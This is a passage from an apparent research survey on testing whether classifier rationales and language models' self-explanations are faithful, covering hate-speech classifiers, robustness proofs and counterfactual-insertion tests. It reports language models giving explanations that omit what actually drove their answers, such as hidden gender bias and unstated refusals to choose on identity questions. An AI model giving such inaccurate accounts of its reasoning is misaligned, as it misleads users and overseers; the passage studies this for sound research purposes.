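The choice of replacement text affects the score. Balkır and colleagues trained the gap-filling model, a version of GPT-2, only on text that people had labelled neutral. A model trained on all the data might complete a text containing "women" with new hateful words. The classifier would then correctly label the text hateful, but the score would be wrong because it would count "women" as the cause. They also avoided filling the gaps with BERT, because it predicts the hidden word correctly about half the time, which makes predictable words look unimportant.

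The resulting texts include "I hate surprises" and "I hate crying". Most are inoffensive, but their quality varies and tends to get worse with more gaps.

Balkır and colleagues trained two BERT classifiers on each of three datasets (Founta, Davidson and Vidgen), one to detect hate speech and the other to detect abusive language in general. They calculated the scores for "women" and "Muslims" in openly hateful test sentences, then checked how often each classifier wrongly flagged neutral or positive sentences about the same groups. The table shows some of the results, with SHAP scores for comparison.

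| Classifier | Word | Necessity | Sufficiency | SHAP | Harmless mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta, hate | women | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 2% |
| Founta, hate | Muslims | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse | women | 0.54 | 0.34 | −0.07 | 2% |
| Founta, abuse | Muslims | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse | Muslims | 0.83 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 22% |

Both words are highly necessary for the Founta hate classifier, so of the two measures, only sufficiency shows that it treats the two groups differently. "Muslims" is often enough to produce the label by itself, and the classifier flags 78 per cent of harmless sentences about Muslims but only 2 per cent of those about women.

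Sufficiency alone would not show that the Founta abuse classifier reacts to hostile wording without taking enough account of the target. Its sufficiency scores are almost the same as those of the Founta hate classifier, but the words are less necessary to its predictions. It flags 37 per cent of sentences that insult objects, such as a complaint about cauliflower, while the hate classifier flags 5 per cent.

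A single importance score can hide these differences. SHAP gives "Muslims" almost the same score in the Founta and Davidson abuse classifiers (0.39 and 0.37), but the Founta classifier flags harmless mentions more than three times as often.

The scores predict these errors only roughly. "Women" has a sufficiency of 0.71 in the Vidgen hate classifier, which flags 36 per cent of harmless mentions of the word. "Muslims" has a similar sufficiency of 0.74 in the Davidson hate classifier, but that classifier flags 78 per cent of harmless mentions.

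Unlike synonym edits, these replacements are meant to change the correct label. Neutral text around "Muslims" usually makes the sentence harmless, so a classifier that still labels it hateful must be relying on something other than the hostile words that the program removed. For this inference to hold, the new text must be neutral and reasonably natural, but it need not keep the original meaning. Necessity is a further check, because a classifier that always gives the same label has a necessity of 0 for every word.

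A tester could adapt the method to protein sentences by training a gap-filling model on sentences that state no interaction. A classifier that relies on "interacts" should then usually stop predicting an interaction when the model replaces that verb, and usually still predict one when the model replaces the other words.

### The smallest change that alters the label

An average can look good even if a few edits do serious damage. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measure the smallest change to the input that alters the label. For text, they change the numbers that represent the words. If $S$ is the set of words the tester may alter, the smallest change has the size

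$$\epsilon^*_S = \min_{\delta} \lVert \delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad f(x + \delta) \neq f(x) \;\text{ and }\; \delta = 0 \text{ outside } S$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers for the whole text and $\delta$ is the change to it. The tester calculates this size twice for each rationale. If the rationale is good, the size should be large when only the words outside it may change, because the label should then be hard to alter, and small when only the rationale may change.

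Hsieh and colleagues prefer small changes to deletion because deleting part of an input means choosing what to put in its place, and that choice can bias the result. If black pixels stand for missing parts of an image, blacking out a dark dog hardly changes the image, so the dog seems unimportant.

Finding the exact minimum is too slow for a modern network, so an attack adjusts the numbers step by step to try to make the classifier change its label. If the attack succeeds with a change of size 2, the true minimum is 2 or less. The result can therefore show that a rationale fails to protect the label from small changes, but cannot prove that it succeeds.

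For text, they tested a classifier that sorts Yahoo! questions into ten topics with 71 per cent accuracy. The table gives averages for 100 questions. Each number combines results for rationales of different sizes, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. Their own method, Greedy-AS, builds a rationale word by word and considers how each word works in combination with others.

| Ranking of words | Changes outside the rationale (higher is better) | Changes inside the rationale (lower is better) |
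|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.71 | 7.64 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 1.74 | 4.04 |
| SHAP | 1.81 | 3.34 |
| Sensitivity to each word | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Greedy-AS | 2.13 | 2.41 |

Greedy-AS does best, as expected, since it was designed to optimise these two scores. The difference between the columns is more relevant to the prediction-shift test. Words chosen by deleting one at a time score almost the same as random words when the changes are outside the rationale (1.74 and 1.71), but far better when the changes are inside it (4.04 and 7.64). A prediction-shift test changes only words outside the rationale, so it may be making the less informative edits. These results come from one classifier and a different kind of edit, but they are another reason to edit the path as well.

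Even small edits need to be realistic. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) objects that such tests, including Hsieh and colleagues', cannot guarantee that the altered inputs resemble the model's training data. In text, slightly changing the list of numbers that represents a word may produce a list that matches no word.

### Proving that no allowed edit changes the label

A proof can rule out what an attack merely fails to find. La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues (2021), in *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, search for a set of words $E$ that satisfies

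$$\forall x' \in \mathcal{B}_E(t):\; M(x') = M(x)$$

This means the classifier $M$ gives its original label to every input in $\mathcal{B}_E(t)$, the set of allowed variations of the text $t$ that keep the words in $E$ fixed. Fixing the whole text always satisfies this condition, so they look for the set with the lowest cost, usually the one with the fewest words, and call it an optimal robust explanation.

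The guarantee covers only the allowed variations. One option is to let the numbers for each word move up to a fixed distance in any direction. This can be very demanding. At a distance of only 0.1, the smallest explanation for a ten-word review that begins "the gorgeously elaborate continuation" was the entire review.

In their main experiments, La Malfa and colleagues instead find the $k$ words whose numbers are closest to those of the original word, then allow every point in the smallest box that contains them. Many points in that box don't correspond to any word.

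One of their two search methods works like this:

1. Propose a set of words to keep fixed.
2. Use a verification program to check whether any allowed variation of the other words changes the label.
3. If none does, the set is an optimal robust explanation.
4. Otherwise, record which words differ in the variations that changed the label.
5. Propose the cheapest set that includes at least one altered word from each of these variations, and return to step 2.

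The verifier considers changes to several words at once, so it can detect backup cues that random synonym edits would rarely remove together.

Searching takes a lot of computation. A search may require many proofs, and the other search method's running time grows exponentially with text length in the worst case. La Malfa and colleagues tested 40 texts of up to 100 words, using fully connected and convolutional networks, which are simpler than BERT.

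They also checked anchors in this way, with boxes based on the 15 or 25 nearest words.

| Network | Texts | Average precision of anchors | Anchors with a proven guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Film reviews | 0.996 | 12.5% |
| Fully connected | Twitter | 0.975 | 7.5% |
| Convolutional | Film reviews | 0.995 | 0% |
| Convolutional | Twitter | 0.971 | 5.4% |

These results are compatible because precision is an average, while a proof must hold for every version of the text. If ten words can each stay the same or change to one of 15 others, there are $16^{10}$ versions, or about 1.1 trillion. A single version with a different label breaks the guarantee but hardly affects the average. Some anchors may also fail only at points in the box that no real text could produce.

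Conversely, La Malfa and colleagues prove that a robust explanation always has a precision of 1 if the random copies come from the same set of allowed variations.

Their method can also start from a rationale that someone else has chosen and find the fewest extra words that make it robust. A tester could start from the dependency path. If the path needed no extra words, keeping it unchanged would be enough to keep the label the same under the allowed edits. If it needed "directly" and "show", the tester would know to examine those off-path words. Applying the method to the models in the 2021 study would require a verifier that can handle BERT.

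A proof shows whether the rationale is complete for one classifier and one set of allowed edits, but not whether those edits are sound. The nearest words may not be synonyms, since the numbers representing words in this study came from training on sentiment, which tends to group words by whether they appear in positive or negative texts. An unchanged label can also have more than one explanation. Looking for the smallest set of words helps, as it does with anchors, but if either of two words is enough to fix the label, the smallest set includes only one of them.

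### Training a model to select its own sufficient words

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, bring several of these approaches under one definition. A sufficient reason is a set of input features, such as words, that keeps the prediction the same when the other features vary. They distinguish three versions:

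- For a baseline sufficient reason, the prediction stays the same when a fixed blank value replaces the other features.
- For a probabilistic sufficient reason, it stays the same with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ when the other features vary at random.
- For a robust sufficient reason, it stays the same for every allowed value of the other features.

An anchor with a precision of 0.95 is a probabilistic sufficient reason with $\delta = 0.05$. The prediction-shift count estimates how close the path comes, on average, to being such a reason when synonyms randomly replace the other words.

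Bassan and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason in a common type of neural network is computationally hard. The baseline version is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. The other two versions belong to classes that researchers believe are even harder.

For an input with $n$ features and any $\epsilon > 0$, it is also NP-hard to find a baseline or probabilistic reason within a factor of $n^{1-\epsilon}$ of the smallest size. This guarantee would be very weak when $\epsilon$ is small, since the whole input is at most $n$ times as large as any non-empty reason. These results concern the worst case and do not predict how long a search will take on an ordinary sentence.

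Their alternative is to train a network that outputs a label together with a short sufficient reason, which they call sufficient subset training. The network gives each feature a score between 0 and 1 and selects those above a threshold. It then processes the input again with the selected features fixed and the others altered. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{pred}} + \lambda L_{\text{faith}} + \xi L_{\text{card}}$$

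The first term penalises wrong labels, the second penalises a different prediction on the altered input, and the third penalises large selections. The constants $\lambda$ and $\xi$ balance the three terms. Without the third term, the network could select the whole input, which is always sufficient.

Depending on the version of sufficiency, Bassan and colleagues train the model by replacing the unselected features with a blank, drawing random values for them, or using an adversarial attack to find values that change the prediction. They tested the approach on image and text classification and report that it produces short, faithful reasons faster than methods that search for them after training, with similar predictive performance.

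The robust version still has no proof, because an attack during training can miss a harmful change. As with contrastive pre-training, such a model is likely to have a low prediction-shift count, because the training directly rewards it for keeping its prediction. The network also has access to the whole text when it selects words, so its selection could signal a label it has already chosen, as with the full stop in the beer review.

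### The measures side by side

In the table, "natural edits" means the edited input must be close enough to ordinary text to show fairly how the classifier behaves, even if the correct label changes. "Sound edits" means the correct label must also stay the same. "Reliance" is the premise that an unchanged prediction shows that the classifier relies on the fixed words.

| Measure | What stays fixed | How the rest varies | Result | Premises still needed |
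|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-shift count | Dependency path | Synonyms replace some words, in one random copy | Average over sentences | Complete rationale, sound edits, reliance |
| Sufficiency | Rationale | Deletion | Average | Natural edits, reliance; complete rationale if people or a rule chose it |
| Comprehensiveness | Words outside the rationale | Deletion of the rationale | Average | Natural edits; complete rationale if people or a rule chose it |
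| Soft sufficiency | More of each important word | Zeros replace some of the numbers for each word | Average | Natural edits, reliance |
| Soft comprehensiveness | More of each unimportant word | Zeros replace some of the numbers for each word | Average | Natural edits |
| Anchors | Short set found by a search | Random words of the same part of speech | Average with a statistical guarantee | Natural edits; reliance, though short sets help |
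| Necessity of a word | Random selection of the other words | Neutral text replaces the word and some others | Weighted average | Natural edits |
| Sufficiency of a word | The word and a random selection of others | Neutral text | Weighted average | Natural edits that remove other evidence for the label |
| Smallest label-changing disturbance | Rationale, then all the other words | Small changes to the numbers for each word | Worst case found by an attack | Natural edits |
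| Optimal robust explanation | Smallest set found by a search | Any point in a box around similar words | Proof | Natural edits; reliance, though small sets help |
| Sufficient subset training | Words selected by the model | Blanks, random values or an attack | Average or approximate worst case | Natural edits, reliance |

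## Label-change tests on language models that explain themselves

A large language model can label a text and then explain the label in ordinary sentences. A tester who treats this explanation as the rationale doesn't need a grammatical rule, annotators or a search to find one. But the explanation is free text that may reword the input or refer to background knowledge, so the tester can't simply keep the explanation's words fixed and edit the rest of the input. In many tests, the tester instead edits the input and checks whether the explanation mentions the edit.

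### Inserting a word

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, introduced the counterfactual test:

1. Have the model label a text.
2. Insert a word or short phrase into the text.
3. Have the model label and explain the new text.
4. If the label is the same as before, try another insertion.
5. If the label has changed, look for the inserted word in the new explanation. If it isn't there, the explanation is unfaithful.

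In one example, the model has to decide whether a statement follows from a description, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). The description is of a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the statement is "A tall person in a suit". The model answers "neutral" and explains that not all men are tall. When the tester adds "blue" before "suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", which is correct because the suit is black. But the new explanation, "A man is not a tall person", does not mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

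If "blue" had not changed the answer, the tester would have learned nothing, because a faithful explanation doesn't have to mention a word with no visible effect. In the prediction-shift count, the same outcome is a success. The counterfactual test also allows edits that change the correct label, as "blue" does, so it doesn't depend on synonyms that keep the meaning.

Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of the language model T5 that they had trained to give labels and explanations. Into the input text they inserted either random adjectives and adverbs from WordNet or phrases from an "editor", a second model trained to find insertions that change the label. With each method, they tried four candidates at each of four positions. The table shows the results for one version of T5 on the sentence-pair task.

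| Source of insertions | Examples with a changed label | Of these, inserted word not mentioned | Unfaithful, as a share of all examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 38.9% | 60.4% | 23.5% |
| Editor | 56.7% | 46.1% | 26.2% |
| Both | 65.0% | 53.3% | 34.6% |

The last column is their main measure. It shares a weakness with the prediction-shift count, because a model that never changes its label scores a perfect 0 per cent regardless of its explanations. The column before it avoids this by including only examples whose label changed.

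Across all versions of T5 and three tasks, both sources together exposed unfaithful explanations for 31 to 59 per cent of examples. Atanasova and colleagues warn against treating this as an overall rate of unfaithfulness, since more insertions would probably expose more cases. They also note that an insertion might change the label by shifting the model's focus to other words, which they expect to be rare but did not test.

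Their other test is closer to a sufficiency test. It builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the label stays the same. For one pair of sentences, the model predicted "neutral", and its explanation was that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. Given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", it labeled the second sentence as following from the first, which contradicts its explanation.

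### Mentioning too much

A model can pass the counterfactual test by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation will then always contain the inserted word. So Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, also check whether explanations leave out words that had little effect. To avoid the threshold problem of counting changed labels, they measure how much the probabilities change.

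Their correlational counterfactual test measures the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the label probabilities before ($P$) and after ($Q$):

$$\mathrm{TVD}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{y}\left|P(y)-Q(y)\right|$$

If the probabilities of three labels change from 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the distance is (0 + 0.7 + 0.7)/2, or 0.7. The faithfulness score is the correlation, over many insertions, between this distance and whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. The score is positive if explanations tend to mention the words with larger effects and about zero if mentions are unrelated to effects, so a model can no longer raise its score by repeating the input in its explanations.

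The table compares the two tests on Llama 2 models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, which gave the label before the explanation.

| Task | Model | Changed labels with no mention of the word (lower is better) | Correlation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs | 7B | 32.5% | 0.245 |
| Sentence pairs | 70B | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 7B | 30.4% | 0.047 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 70B | 24.1% | 0.083 |
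| Spotting nonsense sentences | 7B | 81.3% | 0.040 |
| Spotting nonsense sentences | 70B | 70.0% | 0.172 |

The explanations for multiple-choice questions score best on the original test, but their correlations are close to zero. This is because these explanations are long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most inserted words whether or not those words affected the prediction.

### Explanation length and model size

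*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 75 models from 13 families, with 20,000 insertions for each of the same three tasks. The models of known size had between 500 million and 72 billion parameters.

One example shows why testers can't rely on intuition about which words matter. A tester gave Qwen2.5-72B a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building. The model labelled the statement "An older man is outdoors" as neutral, with a probability of 99.8 per cent. After the tester inserted "greyish" before "building", the model labelled the statement as following from the description, with a probability of 93.8 per cent. Its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention the colour.

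The 2025 study also introduced a simpler score, phi-CCT, which uses whether the label changed instead of how much the probabilities changed, so it can be used with commercial models whose probabilities aren't available. Phi-CCT accounted for 92 per cent of the variance in the original correlation, so it loses little information when computed over thousands of insertions.

Both correlations depend heavily on how often insertions change the label. Let $t$ be the share of label-changing words that the explanations mention, $f$ the share of other inserted words that they mention, and $k$ the number of label-changing insertions divided by the number of others. Then

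$$\text{phi-CCT} = \frac{\sqrt{k}\,(t-f)}{\sqrt{(tk+f)\left((1-t)k+(1-f)\right)}}$$

Suppose $t$ is 0.8 and $f$ is 0.2. If half the insertions change the label, the score is 0.60. If 1.4 per cent do, as happened with Qwen2.5-72B on nonsense sentences, the score is 0.17, although the explanations are just as informative about which words mattered. When label changes are rare, unnecessary mentions lower the score more than missing mentions do, so the score favours short explanations.

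To correct for this, Siegel and colleagues asked each model for explanations of different lengths and plotted $t$ against $f$ for each length. Their F-AUROC score is the area under the outline of these points. The score is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words mattered and 1 if they identify those words perfectly, however rare label changes are.

Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. All the measures also rose with accuracy on the tasks. But these are common-sense tasks, where the real reason for a correct answer usually sounds reasonable. Siegel and colleagues caution that the trend may not hold where a model has an incentive to hide its reasons.

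### Editing whole concepts

Explanations usually refer to concepts, such as a candidate's age or skills, which may involve several words. Matton and colleagues therefore have a language model list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. They then compare how much each concept affects the answers with how often the explanations cite it.

The effect is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers to the edited and original questions:

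$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c' \in C'}\;\sum_{y} P(y \mid x_{c'})\,\ln\frac{P(y \mid x_{c'})}{P(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the original question, $C'$ is the set of alternative values for the concept, and $x_{c'}$ is the question with the value $c'$.

In one example, GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. Over 100 runs, it chose candidate A, a man, 26 per cent of the time and candidate B, a woman, 74 per cent. After the tester swapped their genders, it chose A 70 per cent of the time and B 30 per cent. The effect of gender is therefore

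$$0.70\ln\frac{0.70}{0.26} + 0.30\ln\frac{0.30}{0.74} \approx 0.42$$

None of the explanations mentioned gender, while most cited skills and age.

The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite that concept. Matton and colleagues collected 50 answers to each version of a question. That gives only a rough estimate of each effect, so they used a statistical model that assumes similar concepts have effects of similar size across questions.

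They applied the method to 30 questions designed to reveal social bias. In one, a low-income man was asking for help with measurements and a rich man was checking the oven, and the question is which man is "generally incompetent". The table shows the results for two of the concepts in this question.

| Concept | GPT-3.5: effect | GPT-3.5: cited | GPT-4o: effect | GPT-4o: cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
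| What the men were doing | 0.37 | 100% | 0.03 | 100% |
| Their wealth | 0.28 | 2% | 0.64 | 0% |

GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" and said the question was ambiguous. When the references to wealth were removed, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to choose when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations omit this.

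On these questions, GPT-3.5 had the highest overall score (0.75), followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.62) and GPT-4o (0.56). On 30 medical exam questions, they scored 0.50, 0.30 and 0.34 respectively. The estimates are too uncertain for a firm ranking. For example, the 90 per cent interval for GPT-4o on the bias questions runs from 0.24 to 0.86. A model with a higher score may also have a worse problem, since GPT-3.5's explanations more often hid social bias, while GPT-4o's more often hid the influence of safety training.

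### Replacing or removing what the model cites

A tester can also ask the model which words mattered and edit those. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?*, calculate a decision changing rate in this way:

1. Ask the model to classify a review as positive or negative and name its most important words.
2. Replace those words with blanks.
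3. Ask the model to fill the blanks so that the review expresses the opposite opinion, without changing anything else.
4. Have the model classify the new review.

The rate is the share of reviews whose label changes. A change counts as evidence that the model relied on the words it named, whereas in a prediction-shift test a change counts against that conclusion.

On Amazon reviews averaging 11 words, GPT-4o's rate was 0.69 with one named word and 0.93 with three. On film reviews averaging 213 words, the rate with three named words was only 0.44, probably because the rest of the review still expressed the original opinion. Showing the model a minimally edited review with the opposite label before it chose its words raised the rate to 0.46.

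A high rate shows that the blanks are good places to reverse the opinion, but not that the original words determined the label. In an 11-word review, a model might be able to reverse the opinion by filling three randomly chosen blanks. Tan and colleagues compare three ways of asking for the words but give no results for randomly chosen words.

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to answer 150 medical exam questions and name up to five concepts behind each answer. They then deleted one cited concept at a time from the question and asked it again. Only 23.3 per cent of the deletions changed the answer. They conclude that most cited concepts were not necessary. However, other symptoms that point to the same diagnosis can act as backup cues.

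*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) applies similar checks to alerts about possible money laundering. When the researchers removed evidence, a system with these checks built in scored 0.76 for faithfulness, while a system that only retrieved relevant documents scored 0.57. Here, the system should also update its explanation and citations when an important piece of evidence is removed.

### When the label changes without an edit

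A language model may label the same sentence differently from one run to the next, whereas a trained BERT classifier normally gives the same label every time. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, most language models pick each token by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls the randomness, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that hardware effects can still change the output at zero, and that users can't set the temperature at all in GPT-5.

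This variation can produce many apparent prediction shifts. Suppose a model labels a sentence "interaction" in 92 per cent of runs and "none" in the other 8 per cent. The chance that two runs on the identical sentence disagree is

$$2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08 \approx 15\%$$

If the labels differ in 18 per cent of comparisons after a synonym edit, most of those differences would have occurred without the edit. A tester must therefore rerun the unedited text to set a baseline. Subtracting this baseline from the rate after the edit gives only a rough estimate of the edit's effect, because random variation can also hide a real change. It is better to run each version many times and compare the distributions of labels, as Matton and colleagues do.

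The variation may also explain part of the result on medical questions. Bolla and colleagues ran each original question ten times at a temperature of 0.7, and the models' average consistency ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. Deletions changed a model's answer more often on questions it had answered less consistently (a correlation of −0.47). Bolla and colleagues suggest that consistent answers may come from stable shortcuts. But inconsistent answers will also change more often by chance after any deletion, and the study's score doesn't subtract the changes expected without a deletion.

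Their worked example illustrates the problem. One of the concepts whose removal changed the answer was DiGeorge syndrome, a diagnosis the model had inferred. The printed case doesn't mention the syndrome, so it is unclear what the researchers removed.

Reruns measure how much the output varies without an edit, but not how sensitive the model is to rewording in general. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer in 14.9 per cent of cases, while paraphrasing one sentence changed it in 14.1 per cent. The difference was not statistically significant. Without the paraphrase comparison, the gender-swap result would look like bias.

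They recommend comparing each targeted edit with a paraphrase that changes about the same number of tokens. When they reanalysed an earlier study of how gender and writing style affect medical advice, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect larger than the paraphrase baseline. The method can still detect real effects, since it found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies.

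A prediction-shift test can't use a paraphrase as its baseline, because its own edits are small paraphrases. On a language model, the test needs both unedited reruns and edits inside the rationale for comparison.

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that existing label-change tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. Their reasons include random variation, sensitivity to details such as a missing comma, and language models' ability to answer from stored knowledge after the relevant words are removed. Baselines help with the first two problems. The third can count as evidence, because if the answer stays the same without the words an explanation cites, the explanation may be wrong about what the answer depended on.

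### Checking the tests on known cases

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested faithfulness metrics on explanations that should be faithful or unfaithful by construction. They made two copies of a language model and gave each a different false fact. For example, the first copy was given the fact that Rihanna is a researcher, and the second that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no" to the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", but for different reasons, so the explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful to the first copy and unfaithful to the second.

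A measure's score is the share of such pairs in which it rates the faithful explanation strictly higher. Guessing would give 0.5. The table covers four tasks and two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, so each measure has eight scores. Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out before its answer.

| Measure | What it checks | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Whether an explanation mentions an inserted word that changes the answer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
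| Simulatability | Whether the explanation helps another model predict the answer | 0.02 | 0.01–0.08 |
| CC-SHAP, explanation after the answer | Whether the same input words influence the answer and the explanation | 0.55 | 0.35–0.90 |
| CC-SHAP, chain of thought | The same, for reasoning before the answer | 0.56 | 0.32–0.94 |
| Early answering | Effect of cutting the reasoning short | 0.46 | 0.29–0.75 |
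| Filler tokens | Effect of replacing the reasoning with dots | 0.49 | 0.27–0.82 |
| Adding mistakes | Effect of inserting errors into the reasoning | 0.51 | 0.41–0.60 |
| Paraphrasing | Effect of rewording the reasoning | 0.55 | 0.51–0.61 |

Paraphrasing is the closest to a prediction-shift test, because a changed answer after harmless rewording counts as a sign of unfaithfulness. However, it rewords the model's reasoning, while the 2021 test rewords the input. It was the most reliable measure, with scores significantly above chance in five of the eight cases, but it never scored the faithful explanation higher in more than 61 per cent of pairs. CC-SHAP had a similar average, but its scores varied far more between tasks and models.

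The counterfactual-edit test gives each explanation only a pass or a fail, and a tie counts as a failure. Neither prepared explanation is likely to mention a randomly inserted word, so both usually get the same result. The score of zero therefore does not mean that the test always rates the wrong explanation higher.

Ties also lower the paraphrasing measure's scores when it records only whether the answer changed. For Qwen, it scored between 0.03 and 0.28 this way, compared with 0.51 to 0.61 when it used the change in the answer's probability. This is consistent with phi-CCT's good performance, because yes-or-no results can work well when averaged over thousands of insertions, even though a single result rarely distinguishes two explanations.

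The "known" cases are not entirely certain either. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether each altered model assigned a higher probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one. In one of the four tasks, a city-country analogy task, this happened less than half the time, so the models may not have learned the false facts.

Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, used two faithfulness measures to select model-written explanations as examples for prompts. The measures often ranked different explanations as the most faithful, and this affected how much the chosen examples improved accuracy.

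### Training models to pass

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) turned the counterfactual test into a training method. They insert a word or phrase into the input and reward the model if its explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer, or omits one that didn't. For example, suppose the model is asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report. If adding "secretly" changes its answer from "to be helpful" to "to take credit", its explanation should mention the secrecy.

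Training raised phi-CCT from near zero to as much as 0.66 on new examples from the training tasks, and to 0.69 on a task not used in training. Cheah and colleagues also checked that the models had not simply learned to copy the question or shorten their explanations.

The training and the test use the same kind of edit, as with contrastive pre-training in the 2021 study. Cheah and colleagues also used two kinds of insertion, random words and phrases that push the model towards a user's opinion. When they trained on one kind and tested on the other, the improvement mostly disappeared. Llama 3.1-8B, one of the two models, kept some of the improvement when trained on random words and tested on opinions, but not the other way round. The training may therefore have taught the models to report a particular kind of insertion more than to report their reasons in general.

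### What changes when the model supplies the reasons

The same event, a changed label, can count for or against an explanation, depending on what the tester edited.

| Test | Edit | Changed label | Unchanged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction-shift count | Synonyms outside the rationale | Counts against | Counts in favour |
| Counterfactual test | Inserted word | Explanation should mention the word | No information |
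| phi-CCT | Inserted word | Explanation should mention the word | Explanation should leave it out |
| Decision changing rate | Named words replaced to reverse the opinion | Counts in favour | Counts against |
| Removal of cited concepts | One concept deleted | Counts in favour | Counts against |
| Paraphrasing | Model's reasoning reworded | Counts against | Counts in favour |

With a self-explanation, the tester no longer has to assume that a dependency path contains every important word. If the model relies on "succumbed" to identify a cause of death, its explanation can include that word regardless of the parse. The counterfactual test also avoids treating an unchanged label as proof of reliance. The paraphrasing test still depends on a similar assumption, since an answer that doesn't depend on the reasoning at all will stay the same however the reasoning is reworded.

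An incomplete explanation can still pass the counterfactual test, which checks only for the inserted word and not for anything else that influenced the label. Matton and colleagues cover more by testing every concept they can identify in the question. They also point out that the counterfactual test evaluates explanations of the edited text, so its results may not apply to explanations of the original.

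An explanation can mention the inserted word without describing its role correctly. Siegel and colleagues search for the word or a related form, so an illogical explanation passes if it contains the right word. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* checks the content of explanations by using them to predict the model's behaviour. In that paper, about 15 per cent of the explanations from two small models, and about 7 per cent of those from leading models, caused every predictor to get the answer wrong.

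The edits need not preserve the text's meaning, but they must be natural. In their 2024 study, Siegel and colleagues kept the 20% of random insertions that a language model judged most sensible. For the 2025 study, they inspected such a selection and found many sentences still highly unnatural, so they kept only the top 5%.
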